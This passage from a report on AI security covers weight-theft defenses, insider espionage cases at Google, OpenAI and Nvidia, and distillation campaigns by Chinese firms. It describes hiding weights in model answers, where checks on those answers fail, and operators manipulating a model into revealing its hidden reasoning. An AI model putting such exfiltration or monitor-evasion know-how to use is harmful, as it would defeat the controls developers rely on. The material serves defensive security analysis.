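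- Changing the weights at regular intervals, in ways that leave the model's answers the same, should stop a thief from joining fragments taken at different times. They found that an attacker could put the fragments back into a common form. For one layer they recovered a usable version with little retraining, but recovering the whole model proved much harder.
- Hiding a watermark in the weights that records when and where a copy was made took a tenth of a second on one chip. It survived further training on 1.2 million tokens without error.

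They prefer the watermark because it is cheap and robust, but it does not prevent theft. To read it, the company must obtain the stolen weights, which an intelligence service would keep in its own data center. They did not test deliberate attempts to remove the watermark. Their method of restoring a compressed model uses up to a billion tokens of retraining, over 800 times as many as the watermark test.

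### Outbound limits and fewer copies

Anthropic has given the best public account of outbound limits in use. In May 2025 it announced that it had put "preliminary" bandwidth controls on the secure environments that hold its weights. Its security systems can block unusual traffic that suggests a theft. The company expects eventually to set the limits so low that even a thief who had broken into much of its network would struggle to get the weights out before being detected. Anthropic said the work also forced it to learn how data leaves its internal systems, which helped it detect and respond to other problems.

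Anthropic has not published the limits, so outsiders cannot repeat the calculation above for its models. The controls were among more than 100, including a rule that two people must approve access to the weights. Anthropic's full report describes the security measures as protection against non-state attackers, which is a lower standard than protection against a foreign intelligence service.

Some of RAND's interviewees thought output limits were extremely useful and would barely affect legitimate work, while others thought they were ineffective and very harmful to that work. The figures above suggest that both groups may be right about different systems, since a storage cluster that serves a few researchers needs far less outbound capacity than a service that generates video. RAND recommends that companies facing state attackers enforce the limits in hardware, because an intruder who controls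 a server can change its software settings.

Limits on outbound network traffic do not stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building, so companies still have to deal with insiders. Keeping fewer copies of the weights helps against both network and physical theft. RAND regards it as a precondition for many other protections, because a company cannot monitor access to copies it does not know about. A company with customers on several continents needs many running copies, but it can more easily cut stray checkpoints, test copies and copies on laptops.

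### Protecting the weights while a model runs

Companies can encrypt weights in storage and on the network, but a chip has to use them unencrypted. Confidential computing reduces this exposure. The chip accepts encrypted data, keeps it in a protected area and lets only approved code read it, which is supposed to keep out even the data center's operator. RAND's interviewees overwhelmingly agreed that this was the next step for weight security, but RAND judged that it was not yet ready for production in mid-2024.

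In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society ranked putting confidential computing into use as the fourth most important task in the field. Jain and colleagues report that most models still run without it, partly because it slows responses by roughly 10% to 20%. They also identify gaps where companies do use it. Weights in a chip's main memory are protected by access rules but remain unencrypted, because decrypting them at every step would take too long. The protection does not cover the network between racks of servers, and a single machine without the feature leaves a gap in it.

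CloakLM is designed to protect weights held unencrypted in a chip's memory. AI software normally stores weights in large unbroken blocks and in a predictable order, so someone who obtains a raw copy of that memory can work out which numbers belong where. CloakLM scatters the blocks, loads the model's layers in random order and sends dummy traffic over the connection between the chip and its host computer. The legitimate software keeps a record of where the weights are stored so that it can still use them.

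Jain and colleagues tested CloakLM on models of 8 to 30 billion weights. Using a published method for reading chip memory, they could rebuild up to 11 gigabytes of an unprotected model in about eight hours. With CloakLM on, they could not rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time. They also simulated an eavesdropper on the connection to the chip, who could perfectly rebuild an unprotected small classification model. When the layers loaded in random order, the rebuilt model performed no better than chance. CloakLM did not measurably slow the models' answers, but loading a model took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte.

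These are good results against two known attacks, and Jain and colleagues claim only that CloakLM makes theft harder. A cleverer search might still put the pieces back in order. More importantly, they assume that the computer running the model is trustworthy, since an intruder there could read the map. Brown and colleagues' attacker controls that computer. A company that rents its servers therefore needs both CloakLM, which helps against a hostile neighbor or technician in the data center, and an outbound limit, which helps against an intruder in the company's own software.

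Dedicated hardware could in principle deal with both threats. Banks already keep cryptographic keys in sealed devices that use a key without ever releasing it. RAND proposes a similar device for AI, which would answer questions without letting anyone read out the weights. Gekker and colleagues' participants ranked a tamper-proof module of this kind eighth in importance, and it has yet to be developed. It would be much harder to build than a device that protects a key of a few hundred bytes, because it has to hold terabytes of weights and do an enormous amount of arithmetic on them quickly. A thief might also tamper with the device itself, so chip manufacturing would need to be secure too.

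### Checking the answers for hidden data

If a thief hides weights in a model's answers, the company can check the answers for signs of this. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration (2025)* describes a method based on the fact that a language model chooses each token by a known procedure, which a thief must depart from to encode a message. A separate, trusted system can therefore measure how likely the real model was to give each answer. The method has to allow for some innocent variation, because the same model can produce slightly different numbers for the same question on different chips. The remaining variation sets an upper limit on how much a thief could smuggle out.

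Even a partial check would help a great deal, because a theft takes longer when less of each answer carries hidden data. In the text-only case above, stealing the compressed weights took 188 days with a tenth of each answer carrying hidden data. If checks cut that share to a thousandth, it would take about 51 years. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration (2026)*, published in October, develops the idea with statistical tests meant to stay reliable however often the defender looks at the running results.

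The check requires extra computing, and it fails if the intruder also controls the system that runs it. It covers only the model's answers, so an attacker could send the weights out through an unmonitored connection instead. The method therefore works only alongside strict control of all other outbound traffic.

### The public record of weight theft

The International AI Safety Report found no confirmed theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025, and no confirmed case had become public by early December 2026. However, RAND counted at least one and arguably two irreversible leaks of models that were among the most capable of their time, citing a Meta language model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Neither leak has been publicly tied to a foreign intelligence service.

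Those leaks became known because the files appeared online. A spy agency would have no reason to publish what it took. RAND reports that most intrusions by advanced groups last for years before anyone finds them, and its interviewees' accounts suggest that few state operations become public. A company that discovered a theft might also prefer to tell only the government. If one state theft in ten became public, there would be a 73% chance that none of three successful thefts had.

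The record is also only as reliable as the monitoring behind it. Anthropic described its outbound controls as preliminary in 2025. If a company does not measure the data leaving its systems, its weights could be copied without any sign in its logs.

If a rival state had given its AI companies a stolen frontier model, their products might have improved suddenly, and customers or competitors might have noticed. An intelligence service that kept the model for its own use would leave no such trace. The lack of a confirmed case is therefore modest evidence against widespread commercial use of stolen weights, but very weak evidence that no state has taken any.

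## How spies recruit, place and pressure people inside AI companies

More is publicly known about cases involving people than about stolen model weights. Since 2024, US prosecutors have charged one engineer from Google and another from OpenAI over information they allegedly copied or recorded at work. Congress has questioned the head of Nvidia, the leading AI chip designer, about his relationship with a woman whom US officials suspect of working for Chinese intelligence. So far, no court ruling still in force has tied either engineer or Nvidia's head to a foreign government.

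### How a recruitment unfolds

Intelligence services usually recruit an insider in stages. In the first, spotting, an officer looks for someone with useful access and a reason to cooperate, such as debt, resentment or relatives in the officer's country. AI researchers are easy to spot because their names appear on papers, conference programs and networking sites. The officer then approaches with a cover story that gives the target a reason to keep talking. The first requests are small and break no rules. The officer uses them to test whether the target will do as asked and to get the target used to being paid. Later requests move toward confidential material, and by then the target needs to hide the earlier payments. In the last stage, handling, the target becomes a regular source, with agreed ways to pass on information and receive money.

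Saudi Arabia used Twitter employees to get information about dissidents in 2014 and 2015. Prosecutors said the Saudi government paid one employee, Ahmad Abouammo, $300,000 and gave him a luxury watch, according to Courthouse News' *Judge May Free Ex-Twitter Worker in Saudi Spying Case*. They accused him of looking up private details of two users, one of them a critic of the kingdom with more than a million followers. They accused a second employee, Ali Alzabarah, of looking up 6,000 users before he fled to Saudi Arabia. Abouammo's lawyer called the evidence thin. In August 2022 a jury convicted Abouammo of acting as an agent of a foreign government without notice, and of fraud, money laundering and falsifying records, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Judgment of Acquittal*. He received a 42-month sentence. The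 same method would work on an engineer who can read an AI company's training code.

Intelligence officers now do much of their recruiting online, using the fake consulting firms and AI-made personas that the FBI's Roman Rozhavsky described in a video in spring 2026. The law firm Steptoe, which summarized the video for employers, noted that the messages are often fluent and the firms look credible, so employees can no longer rely on clumsy English as a warning. Working online also lets an officer approach many people at once without traveling or risking arrest. Steptoe advises companies to look out for unusual offers of paid consulting, and to train contractors as well as employees, including those abroad.

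### Remote workers hired under stolen identities

Some foreign actors get hired themselves instead of recruiting an employee, as North Korea's remote IT workers do. Rozhavsky said these workers often use Americans' stolen identities. Accomplices in the United States provide computers or network connections, so the workers appear to log in from inside the country.

A normal background check can miss an applicant who is using someone else's identity, because the name, work history and identity number all belong to a real person with a clean record. The employer has to check that the person on the video call is the person in the documents. The simplest way is to require new staff to appear in person with identification before they receive a computer or any access. Frontier developers do much of their work in offices, which helps, but they also use contractors and outside software firms that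 may hire people nobody has met in person.

### The Google engineer Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding, also known as Leon Ding, moved to the United States in 2010 to study, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and became a permanent resident in 2021. According to the Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the jury heard that he copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information from Google's network to his personal Google Cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The jury also heard that around June 2022 he was discussing becoming chief technology officer of a young company in China, and that by early 2023 he was setting up his own Chinese AI company and acting as its chief executive.

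The files described how Google builds and runs the supercomputers that train its models, including its custom AI chips (Tensor Processing Units), its systems built on graphics processors, its network cards and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. The Justice Department's list includes no model weights. Ding's material was closer to training code and know-how, which help a rival that already has chips use them better.

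Ding's company, Zhisuan, was open about where its expertise came from. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a November 2023 company document that cited experience with Google's computing platform and included the line "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that Ding did not tell Google about either Chinese company, and that while he was in China promoting Zhisuan, he had an intern use his Google badge so that he seemed to be in the office. In late 2023 he applied to a government-sponsored talent program in Shanghai.

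Google's investigators questioned Ding that December. He signed an affidavit saying he had kept no proprietary information, according to Tech Newsday's *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for China-linked startups*. Less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the stolen files to his own computer. Google then discovered that he had appeared publicly in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive. It suspended his access, locked his work devices remotely and reviewed its security logs and camera footage. FBI agents searched his property in January 2024, and a grand jury indicted him in March.

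At trial, Ding's lawyers argued that the documents weren't trade secrets. One of them told jurors that being a bad employee "is not a crime", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). On January 29, 2026, the jury found him guilty on seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage requires that the thief intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government.

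On August 20 the trial judge, Vince Chhabria, overturned the espionage verdict and acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts, but upheld the theft counts. The charges covered the copying between May 2022 and April 2023, and the judge found too little evidence that Ding had the Chinese government in mind during those months. The talent program came later, and even by the last months of 2023, the judge wrote, the evidence suggested only that Ding wanted "to make money off the Chinese government". MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes the judge as saying that nothing at trial linked Ding's colleagues in China to the government.

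On September 1 Chhabria sentenced Ding to just under a year in prison and ordered him to pay more than $189,000 in restitution. The judge thought the recommended range of zero to six months was too lenient for what he called a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". The defense had asked for three months of home confinement and said Ding's career was over. The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, and Ding is appealing his conviction.

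In October the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the Chinese startup investor MiraclePlus, and three firms linked to it. MiraclePlus denied investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*. China's commerce ministry condemned the sanctions and said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

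The best-documented theft from a leading AI company doesn't fit the stages of recruitment. The trial produced no evidence that an intelligence officer spotted Ding, paid him or told him what to copy. The judge saw him as an entrepreneur who stole from his employer to start a business. Google's loss was the same as if he had been recruited, and a security team that looked only for contact with foreign officials would have missed him.

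### The recording device at OpenAI

The case against Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who worked at OpenAI, is still open. Prosecutors say that around September 28, 2026, he hid a recording device behind a television in a conference room that OpenAI's executives used. According to Hindustan Times' *'No spy story'*, the company found it two days later, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the television. OpenAI examined the device, concluded that Alfozan was responsible and went to the FBI. Agents arrested him in early October, and OpenAI fired him.

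He faces one charge, intercepting oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. He has pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors have not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government, and OpenAI said it saw no sign of improper access to model weights, source code or customer data.

Prosecutors have nevertheless told the court about several Saudi connections. UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody* reports their claims that Alfozan opened a folder titled "Saudi Gov Docs" and searched an internal tool for OpenAI's meetings with a Saudi ministry and HUMAIN, the Saudi state AI company. They also say that he often exchanged messages with a representative of the Saudi royal family, and that the representative offered him a role in an AI project in Saudi Arabia. The Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offered to cover his bail. None of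 this is illegal in itself, and governments often help their citizens in foreign courts. His defense pointed out that he had lived in the United States for 15 years and was applying for citizenship.

The judge, Alex Tse, first kept him in custody as a flight risk. In November prosecutors told the court they knew of no evidence that he had spied, taken trade secrets or worked for a foreign government, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. On November 24 Tse, who said "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," ordered his release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew.

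At the same hearing, a prosecutor said investigators had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices, dozens of them of OpenAI meetings, and trade-secret material on his computer. An engineer can have confidential files for legitimate reasons, and theft requires proof of what he meant to do with them. His lawyer expects most or all of the government's concerns to "prove illusory". Prosecutors then tried to revoke his release, and the court scheduled a hearing for December 3. The trial is set to begin on January 20, 2027, though the defense plans to ask for a delay.

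### Jensen Huang and Alice Huang

US officials believe that Alice Huang, who was an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia chips, is a Chinese intelligence asset, according to IANS's *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026), which summarizes a December investigation by The New York Times. China's foreign ministry called the allegation "purely unsubstantiated".

Little public evidence supports the allegation. On November 5, three House committee chairmen called her a "publicly reported" intelligence asset, relying on press coverage rather than a finding of their own. The officials' evidence is not public.

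Huang told the Senate Banking Committee in a written statement on December 3 (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026) that he never gave her sensitive or confidential information, did not believe she was a spy and never received a government warning about her. He had resigned in November, but Nvidia's board voted unanimously to bring him back 11 days later. According to the Albanian news site Albeu, the board cited guidance from high levels of the US government that his return posed no risk to national security.

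Senators of both parties were unconvinced. They concentrated on Megaspeed, which news reports have linked to the smuggling of Nvidia chips into China. Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed on a list of barred customers in June 2025, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Huang said he found out later but couldn't recall when. A senator noted that the decision came during the affair. Huang testified that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, though he accepted that smugglers take computers containing Nvidia chips to China. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reported that senators raised the possibility of subpoenas for Nvidia's board.

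Even if the suspicion about Alice Huang is wrong, her access to Nvidia's chief executive showed that a company may watch its engineers closely but give nobody the job of questioning its chief executive's relationships. Nvidia's chief security officer will now report directly to Jensen Huang, which gives security more weight but doesn't help when he is the person at risk. The board's new committee on national security and export controls is better placed to question his relationships.

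### Romantic approaches, pressure and staff training

The New York Times investigation, based on court records and more than 20 interviews, described approaches to less senior people. An engineer in Google's AI division said a woman started talking to him in a New York gym and claimed to come from a town near his own. According to the Italian site Key4biz, she also claimed to share his interest in climbing, and he met her again the next day near his hotel. He reported her, and Google's security team later told him she was most likely a spy.

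The engineer spoke anonymously. A second person confirmed his account, but the conclusion that the woman was a spy comes from Google's security team, which has not published its evidence. A member of that team estimated that suspected "honey traps", in which someone uses romance or sex to get information, had nearly doubled in a year. No published count supports this estimate, and some of the rise may come from employees who have been trained to report such approaches.

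The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which oversees security at US defense contractors, identified about 2,900 foreign attempts to get sensitive information or technology in fiscal year 2025, up from more than 2,700. Over the same period, the number of reports it received of suspicious contacts fell from about 32,000 to just over 22,000. These figures cover contractors and universities with security clearances, so they are weak evidence about AI companies.

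Foreign governments may also try to frighten employees. In October US authorities arrested a man accused of following and intimidating an employee of Palantir, an American data company that supplies Ukraine. Investigators allege that he acted on instructions from the Russian government, according to Key4biz. Because the alleged aim was to frighten staff rather than recruit them, a company that asks its employees only about suspicious friendships wouldn't hear about it.

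Anthropic, OpenAI and Google told staff this year to be careful with strangers at industry events and not to drink alone in hotel bars. Mint, citing unnamed people familiar with the sessions, reported that OpenAI's training includes a story about a spy who takes a child to a playground to befriend an employee. Staff are also told not to wear the company's logo outside, to use privacy screens on trains and to wipe whiteboards in case cleaners are compromised.

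Most of this advice is easy to follow and sensible whether or not the stories behind it are true. Some companies have also discussed not sending single men to conferences abroad. That would penalize people for their sex and marital status, and it would not have applied to Jensen Huang, who was married.

### Building an insider-risk program

An insider-risk program is the set of rules, records and checks a company uses to make theft by staff harder and to notice it sooner. Ding's case is a useful test of each part because the dates of his actions are public.

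The program starts with least access, giving people only the files and systems their current work requires. Managers decide who needs access to each sensitive project, and permissions expire unless someone renews them. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026) reports that Ding's defense argued many Google employees and contractors could see much of what he took. The jury still convicted him, but sharing a document widely makes it easier to steal and makes it harder to prove in court that it was a secret.

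A second person has to approve access to the most valuable assets, a rule Anthropic applies to its model weights. If one employee in 500 would help a thief, the chance that two people picked at random would both help is one in 250,000. But thieves choose whom to ask, and a busy colleague may approve a request without reading it, so the second person should come from another team and see a stated reason. The rule suits weights because few people need to copy them, but it would be unworkable for design documents that engineers open all day.

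Activity logs record who opened, copied or sent what. Ding moved more than 500 files in about a year, or roughly ten a week, so an alarm that went off only for large transfers would probably have missed him. The destination was the better signal, since an engineer rarely has a good reason to send confidential files to a personal cloud account. Companies can block such transfers or have a person review each one.

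Travel and outside-work rules require staff to declare foreign trips, second jobs, company roles and investments. Dishonest staff will not, so the company needs to check declarations against other records. Ding's badge was used at the office while he was in China, and comparing badge records with his login locations or camera footage could have exposed this. A search of Chinese business news might have turned up Zhisuan months before Google learned of it. People with access to the most sensitive work should also take a clean loan computer when they travel to high-risk countries.

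Exit checks matter because people often take files when they change jobs. Examples from disputes between competitors include the litigation between OpenAI and Apple and xAI's lawsuit against an engineer who left for OpenAI. When someone resigns, the company should end their access, collect its devices and review the logs. Many such reviews cover only the last month or two. Ding stopped uploading in April 2023 and resigned at the end of December, so even a 90-day review would have missed all the original copying. Without the logs from that period, the company could not have checked the affidavit he signed.

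Aviv Nahum, who runs a startup that sells insider-risk software, told The Wall Street Journal (republished by Mint) that companies usually verify a new employee's identity and then trust what the person does. He has a commercial interest in this claim, but Ding's case supports it, since Google hired Ding three years before he began copying files.

### Vetting by nationality

Some Trump administration officials see employing Chinese nationals at AI companies as a security weakness in itself, and allege that some of these employees share secrets with Beijing. Their concern extends to engineers who have no wish to spy, because a 2017 Chinese law requires citizens to support the country's intelligence work and the authorities can put pressure on an engineer's relatives in China. Other authoritarian governments can do the same.

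Excluding foreign nationals would be difficult because the AI industry depends on them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ many, and China supplies much of the world's top AI talent. A company that stopped hiring foreign nationals would lose a large share of its candidates. Some would take their skills, and whatever they had learned in American laboratories, to Chinese competitors.

US law also limits the practice. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers from discriminating by national origin, with an exception for jobs that require a government security clearance. Immigration law restricts hiring preferences based on citizenship unless another law, a regulation or a government contract requires them. Export rules, however, give employers a reason to consider nationality, because showing certain controlled technology to a foreign employee counts as exporting it to that person's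 country and may need a license. Those rules exempt permanent residents. Ding had been one for about a year when he began copying files, and Alfozan received his green card in 2020.

The US government has already tried focusing on one country, through the China Initiative against economic espionage that the Justice Department started in 2018. Many of its cases came to involve academics who had not disclosed Chinese ties on grant forms. The department argued that such concealment was part of a systematic Chinese effort to exploit American research, even when nothing was stolen. According to the American Institute of Physics, critics said the department was prosecuting people for paperwork errors.

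The first of these cases to reach trial accused Anming Hu, a Chinese-born nanotechnology researcher in Tennessee, of hiding work in China from NASA. The FBI admitted at trial that it had watched him for two years after he refused to spy for the United States, as Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* reported. The jury could not agree, and in 2021 the judge acquitted him for lack of evidence that he had meant to deceive anyone. The department ended the initiative in 2022.

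One failed prosecution is too little evidence to judge how useful nationality is as a warning sign, but a hypothetical example can help. Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, 1,000 of them citizens of a rival state. Five employees are stealing secrets, and four of the five are among the 1,000. A citizen of the rival state is then 16 times as likely to be a thief as any other employee, an assumption that is generous to the case for vetting by nationality.

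| Rule | Honest people flagged | Thieves flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Flag every citizen of the rival state | 996 | 4 |
| Flag suspicious copying by anyone | 50 | 4 |
| Flag suspicious copying only by citizens of the rival state | 10 | About 3 |

The second and third rows assume that an alarm for suspicious copying catches 80% of thieves and wrongly flags 1% of honest staff. Flagging by nationality alone finds as many thieves as the alarm but puts 996 innocent people under suspicion. Restricting the alarm to one nationality is a poor choice for a company with secrets worth billions of dollars, because it avoids only 40 investigations a year and lets about one more thief through.

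The restriction also assumes that the company knows which nationality to watch. Saudi Arabia's paid source at Twitter, Abouammo, was a citizen of the United States and Lebanon. Checks based on access avoid this problem, because everyone who can reach the weights would go through the same background check every few years and declare the same outside interests. President Trump's June 2026 memorandum offers willing companies government help with vetting, but vetting cannot replace what employees notice and report. The Google engineer at the gym reported the woman himself, and a Chinese-born engineer who expected to become a suspect might not have.

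## How rivals extract a model's abilities through ordinary access

A rival with no source inside an AI company can still copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, by opening accounts and training its own model on the original model's answers. AI developers commonly use some form of distillation. Since February 2026, American companies and agencies have accused six Chinese firms of distilling American models on an industrial scale through false accounts.

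### From questions to a second model

Three Google researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, introduced distillation in a 2015 paper, according to Quanta Magazine. They trained a "student" model to copy a larger "teacher" by learning from the probability the teacher gave to every possible answer, which carries more information than its top answer alone. If the teacher gives a handwritten digit a 70% chance of being a 7 and a 25% chance of being a 1, the student also learns that the two look alike.

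Companies that sell access to frontier models don't reveal the full set of probabilities, so a rival developer works with the text of the answers. The rival writes, or has a model write, thousands or millions of prompts in an area where its own model is weak, such as fixing software bugs. It sends the prompts to the stronger model and saves each answer, along with any reasoning the model shows. It discards the bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works, and trains its own model to give the remaining answers to the same prompts. The rival can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's attempts and train on the grades.

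Some abilities transfer much better than others. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives scores for DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, and for smaller Qwen models trained on its answers. AIME and MATH are sets of competition mathematics problems. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions, on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Weights active at once | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
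|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest student model still solves most of the MATH problems but does little better than guessing on GPQA. Skill at a narrow, well-practiced kind of problem is easy to transfer to a small model, but broad knowledge requires a large one. The table overstates how well an outsider could do, because DeepSeek was copying its own model and could use the model's full reasoning.

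Distillation also cannot replace reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks that a program can check. The model has to learn from its own attempts, so the developer must supply the chips, practice tasks and engineers. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds open models, writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that a teacher model's answers sometimes make the student model worse, for reasons that are hard to predict.

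Stealing weights gives the thief the whole model, including abilities nobody thought to ask about. Distillation produces only a partial imitation, which the distiller has to pay to train, and the victim can interrupt it by closing accounts. But it requires no break-in, and the distiller can start again with each new release.

### The companies' accusations

In February 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distillation in a memo to Congress, and Google described a single distillation campaign of more than 100,000 prompts against its Gemini model, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks*. On February 23, Anthropic said in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had held over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China,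 so the firms could not simply have become customers.

In a letter to two senators dated June 10, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of a campaign almost twice as large, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reported that the campaign targeted software engineering and the model's ability to carry out long tasks. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* describes two further accusations made in September, both about Moonshot.

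| Accuser and date | Accused | Alleged volume | Accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 exchanges | About 24,000 for all three firms |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million exchanges | (as above) |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million exchanges | (as above) |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Operators linked to Alibaba | Over 28.8 million exchanges, April 22 to June 5 | Almost 25,000 |
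| Anthropic, September 2026 | Moonshot AI | Almost 300,000 requests in ten days | 5,380 |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | People associated with Moonshot AI | 16,000 requests in July | Over 4,000 |

The alleged Alibaba campaign averaged about 26 exchanges per account per day, which is what a busy programmer might send. The OpenAI campaign averaged four requests per account. A company that examines accounts one at a time would therefore miss most of this activity.

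The OpenAI case concerned hidden reasoning, the intermediate steps that a model often writes out and the company keeps from users because they are the best training material for a rival. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* explains that the operators manipulated the model into reproducing this reasoning, without breaking the company's encryption or entering a database. OpenAI said the attempts did not necessarily succeed and that it had stopped them by July 28.

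Anthropic identified the firms in its February report from internet addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, other companies' observations. It said it had traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Outsiders cannot check these claims because Anthropic did not publish the records behind them.

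### NSTM-4 and the September advisory

On April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, sent government departments a memorandum known as NSTM-4. In it, he blamed foreign entities "principally based in China" for distillation campaigns that use tens of thousands of proxy accounts to hide who is asking. In a passage quoted by Asia Times, he conceded that the resulting models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". But he was concerned that they look comparable on selected benchmarks, cost far less and may lack the original's safeguards. The memorandum commits the government to sharing intelligence about the campaigns with American AI companies. In July, Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build its Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*).

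The most detailed official account is a joint advisory, AA26-251A, which the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued on September 8. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. They call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the firms' strategy, as quoted in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*.

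The agencies also wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness". SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies presented no direct evidence of this and did not allege that Beijing directed the work. Published research provides better evidence of official interest. The Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research organization, found Chinese papers on distilling models without being detected, many by researchers affiliated with the military, the defense industry or the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The papers show interest in the technique but do not link the researchers to any of the six firms' campaigns.

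In the advisory, the agencies call DeepSeek's widely cited $5.6 million training cost for its V3 model misleading because it leaves out data gained by distillation. This charge is weaker than it looks, partly because they did not estimate what that data was worth. V3 also came out in December 2024, while most of the American models on the agencies' list for DeepSeek, such as Claude 3.7, GPT-5 and Grok 4, appeared only in 2025. Those models could have helped with later versions of V3, but only the older GPT-4 models on the list could have helped with the original, which the $5.6 million figure covers.

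China's government rejects the accusations. Its embassy in Washington called the April memorandum "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. After the September advisory, embassy spokesman Liu Chang described the allegations as a deliberate attack on China's AI development. On September 9 the commerce ministry said the allegations had no factual or legal basis and called distillation a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Moonshot denied in July that it had made Kimi K3 by distillation. Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters in June, and The Next Web reported that none of the six firms answered requests for comment on the advisory.

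### How much of China's progress it explains

Lambert estimated how much training data Anthropic's February numbers imply. At 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Moonshot and MiniMax would have collected between 150 and 400 billion tokens, most of them by MiniMax. That is enough to noticeably improve a model's post-training. Lambert's team used a 20-billion-token dataset in post-training Olmo 3, an open model. On the same assumption, the alleged Alibaba campaign would have yielded roughly 290 to 720 billion tokens, though much of that might be unusable or repetitive.

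Lambert thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have made a negligible difference, yet DeepSeek makes some of China's strongest models. This is a good argument against treating distillation as the main cause of Chinese progress. It isn't conclusive, because Anthropic could count only the traffic it detected on its own models, and the agencies say DeepSeek also drew on models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

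Epoch AI estimates that distillation could let a developer approach the frontier's broad abilities with several times less computing power. The leading American companies have about ten times as much computing power as their Chinese rivals, so distillation would narrow the gap without closing it. Epoch AI calls the evidence patchy, and its examples rely on different measures, such as tokens used in one case and model size in another.

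*Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), a post by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, argues that copied answers help even less. It says they give a model a useful start, but the large gains come afterwards from the developer's own reinforcement learning. DeepSeek showed that a model could be trained without copied answers when it built a version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, though the process was less efficient and the result a little odd. If American companies cut off access, Chinese firms could also pay Chinese experts to write the same kind of data, though this would cost more.

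Lambert and the Zyphra researcher work on models that learn from other models' answers, so they have a reason to understate the importance of this practice, while Anthropic and OpenAI have a commercial reason to overstate it. ChinaTalk's estimate of about seven extra months' lag also covers other ways of following American companies, so distillation alone probably accounts for less. The public evidence supports calling distillation a real help, especially with coding and long tasks, but not calling it "core", as the agencies do.

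Knowing why firms distill also helps predict who will do it next. The blog Interconnected argued after the February accusations that the three firms were all independent companies short of good training data. The later accusation against Alibaba, one of China's largest technology companies, suggests that the incentive is not limited to such firms. Lambert offers another explanation, that Chinese firms with money but few chips can use American models as a way of renting American computing power.

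### Defenses and what they cost

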